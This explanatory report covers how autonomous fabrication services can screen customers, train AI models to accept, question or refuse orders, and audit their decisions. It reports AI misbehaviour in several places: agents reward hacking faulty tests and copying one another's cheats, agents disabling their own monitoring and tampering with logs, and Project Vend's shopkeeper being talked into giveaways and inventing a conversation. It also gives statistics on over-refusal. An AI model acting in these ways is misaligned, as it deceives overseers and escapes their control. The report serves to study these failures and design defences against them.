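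The test covered sanctioned organisations in ten Western countries and left out individuals, partly because the lists spell many people's names phonetically. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested such names by screening 12,200 fictional bank customers against the British and EU lists. Fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, 90.5% of those with Russian-style names in Turkish spelling, and only 69% of those with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a model that compares names by learned patterns raised the last two figures to 96% and 74%, so about a quarter of these Arabic-origin names still produced no alert for a reviewer to check.

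Huyut then had three language models review the alerts under a written policy. The most selective sent only seven innocent customers to an investigator, while a simple rule based on dates of birth sent 298. But after Huyut excluded 21 test customers with faulty birth dates, the models wrongly cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, while the rule cleared none. One model treated trivial differences between dates as conflicts, and another mistook reordered or mistyped names for different names. Huyut concludes that such models can reduce the workload only if they are used after a fixed date check and every doubt about a name goes to an investigator.

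Most customers of a fabrication service are companies, which have no date of birth, but the service could compare registration numbers instead where the list gives them. The extra model in Huyut's test helped most with Cyrillic names, and the lists often include these in Cyrillic, so the service should also ask for the company's legal name in its original script.

A second check may catch some of the remaining errors. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes using one model to judge whether two watchlist entries are the same and another to look for reasons that judgement might be wrong. If the models disagree, a person decides. To test its own software, a service could start with *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark drawn from 293 datasets in 45 jurisdictions.

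### When a listed company owns the customer

Even perfect name matching won't find a listed company that orders through an unlisted subsidiary. The US Entity List traditionally covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm abroad and order in that firm's name.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed entities hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, so C falls under the restrictions, and the exporter must follow whichever owner's requirements are stricter.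 If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D as well, although A and B's combined interest in D is only 25%.

Exporters would have to establish who owns their customers, and could be liable even for innocent mistakes. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but didn't know how much, it would have to find out, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. A smaller stake, or shared board members, wouldn't trigger the restrictions automatically but would be a red flag. The government's free screening list would no longer name every restricted company.

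BIS expected the main change to add only 170 licence applications a year, and it estimates that the form takes about half an hour to complete. Most of the work would be investigating the owners of customers who turn out not to need a licence. BIS acknowledges that this takes longer than checking names, especially when the company is privately held.

The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS has extended it to January 10, 2027, and the date could easily move again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing extended a suspension of its own by two months.

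American services shouldn't wait for the Affiliates Rule before asking who owns their customers. The Treasury Department's blocking sanctions already cover companies that are at least 50% owned by people under those sanctions. The Affiliates Rule also wouldn't cover American companies owned by companies on export-control lists, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule*. A service that delivers to such an American company within the United States still needs to ask whether the parts will go abroad.

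### More checks for riskier goods

Graduated access asks little of customers who order low-risk goods and more of those who order risky ones. If a manufacturer asked every customer for an ownership chart, few would buy simple parts such as aluminium brackets from it.

Wybitul proposes such a system for AI models that answer scientific questions. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, users who want gene-editing protocols must verify their identity, and those who ask about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. Wybitul argues that verification clearly helps when the model would otherwise refuse, because honest users can then get answers. Verification is harder to justify for requests that the model now answers freely, since it would add work for honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering all pathogen-related questions would affect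 only 0.85% of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, put more weight on institutions. Their proposal concerns AI tools for designing proteins and has three tiers, which all apply to every user:

1. A university, company or other research institution confirms who the researcher is and vouches for the proposed use. It can also sponsor an outsider, and it risks its own access if it vouches carelessly.
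2. Software screens what the researcher produces. A sequence resembling an influenza protein would pass review if the researcher had declared work on influenza vaccines, but would need an explanation from someone who had declared a study of mitochondria.
3. The provider watches for patterns over time that don't fit the declared work. A person must review the evidence before anyone loses access.

A fabrication service could combine the two ideas. For an uncontrolled bracket delivered within the country, contact details, payment and a list check may be enough. A customer ordering corrosion-resistant valve bodies would need a verified identity, known owners and an end use that the plant confirms. For a firearm receiver, the customer would need the appropriate licence, perhaps carried in a digital token like those some customers use to order DNA. Each approval should cover one type of goods,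 so that a history of buying brackets doesn't qualify a customer to buy valve bodies.

Nobody seems to have tested either proposal as a whole, though some components have been used or studied. Commercial services already verify identities, researchers have measured the errors of list matching and sequence screening, and American rules on dangerous pathogens have long relied on institutions to control access. But Wybitul calls the access framework a high-level proposal and says the methods for sorting answers into risk categories still need validation. Feldman and colleagues leave the thresholds for the second and third tiers to later trials. Neither paper measures how many harmful users the checks would stop or how many honest ones would give up.

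Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, and that a researcher with a genuine post could misuse the tools slowly. Vouching would work less well in manufacturing, because a university employs its researchers and can discipline them, while no comparable body is responsible for a trading company. The nearest substitute is the plant that will use the valves, but it can confirm only that it expects them.

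### Who is the customer when software places the order?

Suppose a drone maker tells its AI purchasing agent to buy fifty brackets for a prototype. The agent sends the drawings to several services, compares the quotes and places an order. The drone maker is the accountable customer. An AI agent can't hold a licence or answer for a false declaration, so the service needs a person or company to accept responsibility for the order. The service should put the four questions to that party.

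A broker or reseller can be accountable for what it tells the service, but someone else will use the parts, so there is a second party to check. Brokers have a fair commercial reason to hide their clients' names from a manufacturer that might approach those clients directly, and the service can accept this for ordinary brackets. For riskier goods, the broker could name the end user to compliance staff only, under an agreement that they won't share the name with the sales department. If the broker refuses, the service can't tell whether the order fits the end user's work and should decline it.

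AI agents could add more intermediaries between the customer and the laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes research tasks passing between people and AI agents at several institutions, with each party paid for its part. The agent that contacts a laboratory may be several steps from the person who wanted the experiment. The laboratory should ask for that person's institution and for proof that each intermediary had authority to pass on the request.

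Such proof could be a signed mandate that names the company, identifies the agent by a cryptographic key, and states what the agent may order, in what quantity, where it may be delivered, and when the agent's authority to order expires. The service would verify the signature, check that the company hadn't withdrawn the mandate, and compare the order with its limits. If an agent with a mandate for brackets ordered valve bodies, the service would hold the order until an employee of the company explained it.

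By 2026, several companies and industry groups were building parts of this:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent buy things on instructions that the user approved beforehand, such as concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, describes a companion standard developed with Mastercard, Verifiable Intent, which is meant to keep the agent's actions accountable.
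- The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, is using both as starting points for its own specifications. In April it also formed a working group on how agents prove who they are.
- Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are developing a "know your agent" framework to make different schemes work together, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026).
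- EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports.
- Visa has released a new version of an agent wallet that uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

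PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so a service will probably have to accept several.

These schemes should help a service establish that an agent is acting for a real account holder and within its instructions. But they are designed for payments, and a valid payment doesn't show who owns the buyer or what the part is for. A front company could issue its agent a valid mandate. Many business customers also pay by invoice, so a card credential may not be available.

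If a service asks a customer's AI agent what a part is for, the agent may make up a plausible answer based on the drawing, even if nobody at the customer's company meant to deceive anyone. That may not matter for low-risk goods, but for anything riskier, the service should get an end-use statement directly from a named employee of the customer and keep it with the order.

### Sharing alerts between services

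A purchasing agent seeking the best price on each part will often split one machine's components among several services. Honest split orders may become much more common, making dangerous ones harder to notice. No service can see the pattern by itself, as researchers showed when they bought pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from dozens of DNA suppliers.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that providers share an exclusion list, so that a user barred by one for misuse couldn't move to a competitor. They compare this to banks sharing information about suspicious customers. But the list helps only after someone has caught the customer, which may never happen with a well-planned split order.

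To detect split orders, manufacturers have to compare ordinary orders, most of them from innocent customers, which raises three legal problems. First, privacy law may restrict the transfer of personal details, such as the name and address of a sole trader. Second, manufacturers usually promise to keep orders confidential, and an order can reveal a product before its launch. Third, fabrication services are rivals, so sharing information may breach competition law. They could use shared customer names, volumes and prices to divide the market, and an agreement to refuse the same customer could count as an unlawful boycott.

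An independent body could reduce all three risks. Each service would send it a few details, such as the type of part, the delivery address and a scrambled customer identifier, but no prices or drawings. The body would alert the services involved if the parts appeared to belong together. Each service would then investigate and decide for itself, without agreeing with the others to refuse. The services would need to disclose the arrangement in their terms of service, and lawyers would have to check it in every country where members operate. A US law protects financial institutions that share suspicions about money laundering, and fabrication services would probably want similar protection before they joined.

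If the identifiers are scrambled, two spellings of a name produce completely different values, so the body would miss the matches that fuzzy software has trouble finding. Registration numbers don't have this problem, but they are as easy to guess as short DNA sequences, so the body would probably need a divided secret key like SecureDNA's.

Shared lists also spread mistakes. Suppose ten services each wrongly bar 1% of honest customers, independently. An honest customer who deals with all ten has nearly a 10% chance of being barred by at least one. If every service automatically follows a shared list, a single wrongful bar shuts the customer out of all ten services instead of one. Each entry should therefore state the evidence, expire after a fixed period and be open to appeal. Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to whoever runs the system.

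### The burden on newcomers, small firms and foreign customers

Large manufacturers least need checking, and they also find strict checks easiest to pass because they have compliance departments, public accounts and years of past orders. A new firm has none of these, and it spends the same hour proving its end use for a $200 prototype as for a $200,000 production run.

Legitimate customers from some countries may also find checks harder to pass. People who share a common name with someone on a sanctions list will face repeated questions, and differences in spelling make it harder to clear them. Wybitul warns that certificates available only in some countries could shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues are less worried about excluding unaffiliated people, because they see little reason for such people to need powerful biological design tools. That argument doesn't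 apply to a machine shop, where inventors working alone are normal customers.

Defenders of strict checks can reply that a new company is an obvious way for a refused customer to try again, so a service can't ignore a customer's lack of history. They can add that under a graduated system most new customers would order simple parts such as brackets and never face the stricter checks. Both points are sound, but neither helps an honest start-up that needs corrosion-resistant valves and is based in a distrusted country.

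Such a customer needs another way to qualify. It could use a sponsor, as Feldman and colleagues describe, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who can't obtain the usual certificate. A service could also accept a letter from an established buyer, a site visit or a video call from the workshop in place of a trading history. The service should pay part of the cost of these checks, because small customers will otherwise go to a competitor that doesn't check them. For AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. A similar subsidy could help small workshops pay for customer checks.

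Customers also need a way to contest a decision. Under an EU anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027, banks and other covered firms may use AI to accept or refuse a customer only with "meaningful human intervention", as Huyut notes. The regulation also lets the customer ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. Most fabrication services fall outside that regulation but could adopt the same practice. They may sometimes have to withhold details that would help a dishonest customer invent a more convincing story, but they can nearly always say which document is missing.

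Export law requires services to treat some destinations differently. If a service adds checks beyond what the law requires, it should be able to show that they find problems. If customers from one country wait twice as long as others, but holds on their orders turn up no more problems, the service is delaying them for no benefit and should change the rule.

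## How can an AI system be trained to refuse the right orders?

File and customer checks supply evidence, but the service still has to decide what to do with each order. In an autonomous service, a model makes most of those decisions, so its developers have to teach it which orders to accept, question or refuse. Most published research on refusal is about chatbots that answer questions, and only some of it applies to a manufacturer.

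### Six responses to an order

| Response | What the service does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Makes and ships the order | There are no red flags, or the customer has explained them |
| Ask | Puts a question to the customer before production | One missing fact would probably settle the matter |
| Hold for a person | Stops the order until a named reviewer decides | The answers conflict, or a mistake would be serious |
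| Make with conditions | Limits the quantity, the delivery address or the partners that may see the drawing | The order is acceptable only within those limits |
| Refuse | Declines, and says why where it can | The order is illegal, or doubts remain after an inquiry |
| Report | Tells the compliance officer, who may tell the authorities | Someone appears to be attempting a crime |

A model that can only accept or refuse has no good response to the order for sixty valve bodies described earlier. The order has three red flags, but most customers with those flags are probably honest. Accepting it would ignore the duty to inquire, while refusing it would turn away a company that may only need to name a fertiliser plant. A refusal also ends the conversation, so the service learns nothing more about a buyer who may try a less careful shop.

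The responses also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. An unnecessary question delays an honest customer by a few hours, and an unnecessary refusal may lose that customer for good. A mistaken report could put an innocent company under investigation, so the model should draft reports and a person should send them.

### From examples to a written policy

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good decisions. Each example would contain an order, the customer's details and the response an experienced compliance officer would give. Training makes the model more likely to give that response. The model may still learn the wrong lesson. For example, if every refused order in the examples came from a trading company, it may learn to refuse trading companies.

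The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same order, a grader (often another model) scores each one against a written policy, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) mentions an OpenAI method that splits the policy into clauses to give more detailed feedback. A manufacturer's clauses might cover whether the model asked about the end use when it saw a red flag, and whether it kept an unclassified drawing in the country. The model is likely to mishandle cases the policy doesn't cover.

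Developers can also train a model to reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment, and used it for its o1 and o3 models:

1. Developers attach the relevant policy to each request and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out unsafe answers.
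4. Developers remove the policy from the request and train on what remains, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules by itself.
5. Reinforcement learning then refines the result.

A manufacturer shouldn't rely only on what the model learned in training, because export rules change more often than most companies retrain their models. It should also give the model the current policy with each order.

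Even though o3 reasoned about the policy, its refusals were inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that opened more bluntly. It had learned to base its response on the user's apparent intent, which a careful buyer can disguise.

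### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, concentrates on whether the model's output is safe. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and refusing with an explanation and an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each response earns the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

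where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal earns very little. A response can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt from each model. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful than the other model's, by over one point on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model only refused. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

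Human reviewers then compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3 on a separate set of 620 biology prompts. Among the unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's could cause moderate or high harm. GPT-5 is a stronger model in other ways, so the new training can't explain all of that difference. The controlled comparison of the first two models is better evidence, but their training differed in both the examples and the reward, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

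The method only partly suits manufacturing. A grader can judge a chatbot's harm by reading its text, but the harm from a machined part usually depends on who receives it, so a grader usually can't judge it by inspecting the part. Inspection is enough for items such as firearm receivers, which a service without a licence should refuse to make whatever the customer says. For ordinary parts, the grader has to judge whether the service made adequate inquiries.

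A manufacturer also has to be careful not to score an acceptance as safe just because the customer turns out to be honest, since the model could then learn to accept nearly everything. Suppose accepting an order immediately earns a reward of 1 if the customer is honest and 0 if not. If *p* is the chance that the order is harmful, the average reward is 1 − *p*. Asking a question first is always safe but slightly less helpful, so suppose it earns 0.9. Asking then beats accepting only if *p* is above 10%. Harmful orders are so rare that *p* may be lower than that even for an order with several red flags.

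The manufacturer can avoid this by scoring whether the model followed the policy, as Yuan and colleagues did. Accepting an order with an unexplained red flag would score zero for safety even if the customer was honest. Accepting an order without red flags would earn the full reward, so the model would have no reason to question routine orders.

### Separate classifiers

A service can also train a separate classifier, a model that doesn't talk to the customer and only scores the order or the conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the service holds the order. The developers can update the classifier without retraining the main model, and it can still flag an order after a customer has persuaded the sales agent to accept it. But a classifier can use only the information the service gives it, and because harmful orders are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

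OpenAI describes using a similar arrangement for agents, in which a monitor reviews everything an agent has done in a session, looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the work. Reviewing the whole session matters because each step may look harmless on its own. OpenAI also warns developers that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions, which surely include starting production on a doubtful order.

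### What the refusal studies measured

None of the following studies tested fabrication orders, but they show how models behave when a request is ambiguous.

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, put 512 scientific prompts to four models. About 86% of the prompts concerned controlled substances, including medicines, and the rest concerned hazardous industrial chemicals or plastic recycling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of all the prompts, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%, and Mistral's model none. These models are now old, and the percentages don't show which was best, because some prompts were ordinary pharmacology questions and others were requests for ways to make a drug more potent. A useful test needs to specify the right response to each prompt.

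In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) classified the reasons why a rule might not deserve obedience, such as that the authority exceeded its powers or that someone applied the rule retroactively. They then had a model generate 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, including a control group in which the rule was fair. Across 18 model configurations, the models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about indefensible rules, and still declined 59.6% when the researchers excluded requests that needed knowledge that is dangerous in its own right.

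A manufacturer can't let its model ignore export law just because a rule seems unfair, so the headline figure matters less here than the models' reasoning. The models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of these cases, but often still declined to help. A model's stated understanding of an order may have little influence on its decision, so developers should grade both the decision and the explanation. Making a model more permissive doesn't solve the problem either. Grok-4 helped people evade bad rules most often, at 58%, but it also helped them evade a third of the fair ones.

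Pattison and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32 models in which the safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89. The safe-completion results are evidence that safety doesn't require over-refusal, since the same change in training improved both safety and helpfulness.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest template for testing a manufacturer. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. On average, the 20 models tested answered all five wordings of the ambiguous request safely in only 53% of the sets, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25%. A dishonest customer could therefore resubmit an order with different explanations until the model accepts it, so a service should link repeated orders for the same part.

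Graders judged 58% of the high-level answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. When the model helped with a safer task instead, only 19% of its answers were judged unsafe. By analogy, making fewer copies of a dangerous part is a poor compromise. If a film company wants a gun component as a prop, the service could offer a solid replica that can't work.

Some models failed because they didn't recognise the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, gave unsafe detail when answering a request but often chose a restricted answer when later asked what the right approach would be. More training on what is dangerous may not help such a model, but a separate check on its output might. These results depend on automated graders, which differed from human graders much more on ambiguous requests than on benign or malicious ones.

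There is less evidence about agents that act than about models that only answer. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment training evidently can improve what agents do as well as what they say. But an agent that stays within its authorised task could still machine a harmful part for a customer it was authorised to serve.

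### A training set of paired orders

A manufacturer could adapt the matched sets by keeping the drawing, material and quantity the same and changing only the customer or the stated end use. This table uses an order for fifty drone brackets.

| What changes | Right response |
|---|---|
| A verified crop-survey company wants them delivered to its domestic workshop | Accept |
| The same company writes its order note in awkward English | Accept |
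| The same company wants them delivered to a partner abroad | Ask about the partner, the end use and the export classification |
| A reseller won't name the user and gives a freight forwarder as the destination | Hold for a person |
| A defence contractor has an export licence for this part | Make with conditions, shipping only to the licensed recipient |
| The customer writes that the drones will attack a crowd | Refuse and report |

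The second row is as important as the last. A model that changes its decision because of awkward English has learned to use language as a sign of guilt and will treat many foreign customers unfairly. The set should include other differences that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an unfamiliar surname or a less polite message.

The developers should count a set as correct only if the model handles every order in it correctly. A model that gets 90% of individual orders right, with random mistakes, would get all six right in only 53% of sets. This scoring is much harsher, but it exposes a model that accepts or holds every order.

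The training set should also contain:

- large numbers of ordinary orders, so that the model doesn't come to expect trouble;
- conversations in which the customer changes the story, claims an emergency or complains about the delay;
- orders in which the warning is outside the design file, as in Quicksilver's satellite job;
- a short reason for each decision, and the question the service should ask if it needs more information.

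Published cases are worth including because they show mistakes that real companies made. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in its agents, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. The developers should keep some cases out of training, since a model that has memorised them may still fail on a new one. They should also use designs that are invented or not export-controlled, so that they can share the set without breaking export law.

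Specialists will disagree about how the system should respond to some orders. Two compliance officers could label each order independently, and the developers could treat a disagreement as evidence that a person should decide that order. The developers should interpret even a good score on the finished set cautiously, since a model may behave differently on orders that look like a test.

### What happened when Claude ran a shop

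A manufacturer's model will also be trying to sell things, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how that can affect a model's judgement. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and negotiated with customers. Most customers were Anthropic employees, and many customers tried to make it misbehave.

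Anthropic reports that in the first phase, the model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But customers talked it into numerous discounts, and it gave away some products, including a tungsten cube. It agreed to stop offering discount codes but resumed within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added better tools and appointed an AI manager. Sales and profits improved, but three incidents would worry a compliance officer:

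- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both the shopkeeper and its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security officer, on less than California's minimum wage and without any authority to hire.
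- An employee alleged that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. The shopkeeper believed this without evidence, and later announced that a member of staff had won election as chief executive.

The model recognised obviously dangerous requests but missed illegal ones that looked like ordinary business. It also accepted unsupported statements from customers. Most risky fabrication orders look more like the onion contract than a request for poison, and a false end-use statement works much like the invented vote.

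The models are more than a year old, and Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation, so a current model with stronger safeguards would probably do better. But Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, and manufacturers will want helpful models too.

The AI manager was a weak safeguard. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both used the same model. Compulsory procedures worked better. When Anthropic required the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

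A manufacturer should use different models for selling and screening. The screening model should have no access to revenue targets, and its helpfulness score should measure whether honest customers get what they need, with no extra reward for larger orders. The manufacturer should require the screening model to complete a fixed checklist, with evidence for each answer, before releasing a job.

The manufacturer also has to limit false accusations. In the first phase, the shopkeeper invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it became suspicious of the company and threatened to find another supplier. A screening model could likewise accuse an honest customer because of something it invented, which is another reason for a person to check the evidence before the service refuses an order or reports a customer.

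### Bad decisions can spread between agents

A large service may run hundreds of agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such groups, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed only to pass the test, which its instructions prohibited.

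In the first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's successful cheat in the shared record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

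A fabrication service could have a similarly faulty test if, for example, its software releases an order once the end-use field contains any text. An agent under pressure to clear a backlog might itself enter "industrial" in the field. If other agents can see that the order went through, they may start doing the same, and the service's records will show a completed check on every order.

The experiments involved only programming, and the researchers planted the first cheat in most of them, so it isn't clear how often this would begin or spread in a real factory. The results do suggest some precautions:

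- Agents should see past decisions only after a specialist has approved them as precedents. A service should remove bad decisions from the shared record, since a label saying "rejected" offers limited protection.
- Each order should start with a fresh agent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the first figure fell to 39%.
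- Agents should be able to warn one another about a faulty check. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

### Limits the model cannot change

Training makes a bad decision less likely but can't rule it out. A model can also interpret its instructions in unexpected ways. For example, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A service should therefore enforce its most important limits in ordinary software that the model cannot alter.

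Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues built such a system for a chemistry laboratory in Toronto (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026). Their agent chose which samples to analyse, but it had no direct connection to the instrument. A researcher approved the method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections, then separately switched on the agent's ability to act. Software checked each request against those limits before the request left the laboratory server, and a second program on the instrument's computer checked it again.

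The agent made 465 requests to its software tools during the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them (2.6%). Most were routine problems, such as a sample that was already in the queue, but one was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had given permission. After the software blocked it, the agent posted the request for the researcher to review. All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples, so the checks didn't prevent it from working unattended.

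These checks covered whether the agent had permission to act, not whether the experiment was hazardous. A fabrication service would also need rules about the order itself, starting with the earlier ones on unclassified drawings and firearm receivers. To protect the screening, no machine should start without a digital release from the screening system, which the sales agent can't issue, and no agent should be able to delete a red flag, edit a watchlist or turn off its own monitoring.

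The checks have to come before production. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* notes that an agent may finish an action before the monitor detects a problem, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. Even if a shop can still scrap a part that hasn't left the building, it can't recall a drawing that has reached another country.

Fixed rules can't judge whether an explanation is plausible, so the service still needs the model. The service can rank the possible responses from least to most strict, perhaps as accept, make with conditions, ask, hold and refuse. It would then always follow the stricter of the rule's response and the model's. The model could hold an order that passes every rule, but only an authorised person could release an order that a rule has stopped. A customer therefore couldn't get a stopped order released by persuading the model.

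The rules will sometimes need to change, and designers should plan for that. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the researcher decided to measure every sample about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the database without passing through the approval step. It did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. In a factory, the same shortcut could let a manager under deadline pressure lift a hold without recording a reason. The service should provide a quick way to change a limit that requires a second person's approval and leaves a permanent record. It should also test its emergency stop on a harmless job, since Liu and colleagues had not yet tested theirs.

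## How can refusals and acceptances be audited?

A service can write good rules and train a model on them without knowing whether its decisions are right. To find out, someone outside the sales and screening teams has to review past orders and judge whether the service responded correctly given what it knew at the time. That person needs good records, a sensible way to choose which orders to examine, and some test orders for which the right response is already clear.

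### What a decision record should contain

Suppose an auditor asks in 2028 why the service released the sixty valve bodies. To reconstruct the decision, the auditor would need the following:

| Part of the record | Contents | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Every version of the files, the quantity, the delivery address, all messages and the contract terms | The warning may not be in the design file |
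| Checks | Each check's input, score, threshold and result, and the date of any list it used | A customer that was on no list in March may be on one by April |
| Policy and model | The policy version, the exact model version, its instructions and its settings | To distinguish a bad rule from a good rule that the model misapplied |
| Decision | The response, the reason and the evidence for it | To see whether the evidence supports the reason |
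| Human action | Who approved or overrode the decision, when, why, and what information that person had | A manager may have seen the price but not the drawing |
| Outcome | Shipment, complaints, and any later warning about the customer | To connect the decision to its results |

The record should include the model's original output, because the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model before the audit, and the auditor couldn't then rerun it. The service should also record orders it refused and orders customers abandoned during a hold. Otherwise an auditor can study only the customers whose orders were accepted.

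The agents that accept or refuse orders shouldn't be able to edit the records of those decisions. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with logs of their own activity, according to ifeng Tech's summary of a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A service could send each record to storage that only compliance staff control, and give an outside party a daily hash of the records. If anyone later changed a record, the records would no longer match the hash.

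Auditors need some screening too, because letting a foreign national read a controlled drawing may count as an export.

### How long to keep the records

The EAR require exporters to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If the service shipped the valve bodies in 2027 and learned of a resale in 2029, it would have to keep the file until 2034. The ITAR also require five years, generally counted from the licence's expiry, or from the transaction if the exporter used an exemption. The Treasury Department has required ten years for sanctions records since March 2025.

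Gene-synthesis guidance sets a longer record-keeping period than the export rules. The Department of Health and Human Services recommended eight years in 2010, to match the time limit for prosecuting certain terrorism offences, and the national policy of November 2026 requires the same.

The EAR generally don't require a company to keep records of a preliminary inquiry it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. A service that deletes all its refused orders could therefore break the law by deleting the most suspicious ones. The simplest policy is probably to keep every held or refused order for ten years and to delete routine bracket orders once the legal minimum has passed, since privacy law in many countries discourages keeping personal details longer than necessary.

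### Sampling accepted orders

Reviewing a random sample of accepted orders is a good way to find procedural mistakes. If reviewers examine 1,000 accepted orders and find 20 with an unexplained red flag, the rate for all accepted orders is probably between about 1.2% and 3.1%. The service can track this rate each quarter and find out which step is failing.

Randomly reviewing orders is a poor way to find harmful ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 orders, six of the ten harmful ones were ordinary brackets that the detector could not recognise as harmful. A random sample of 1,000 orders would have only about a 6% chance of including any of those six, and the reviewer might well approve it again. A service can improve the odds by sampling more orders from new customers, resellers and unusual destinations, but it then has to weight the results before using them to estimate an overall rate.

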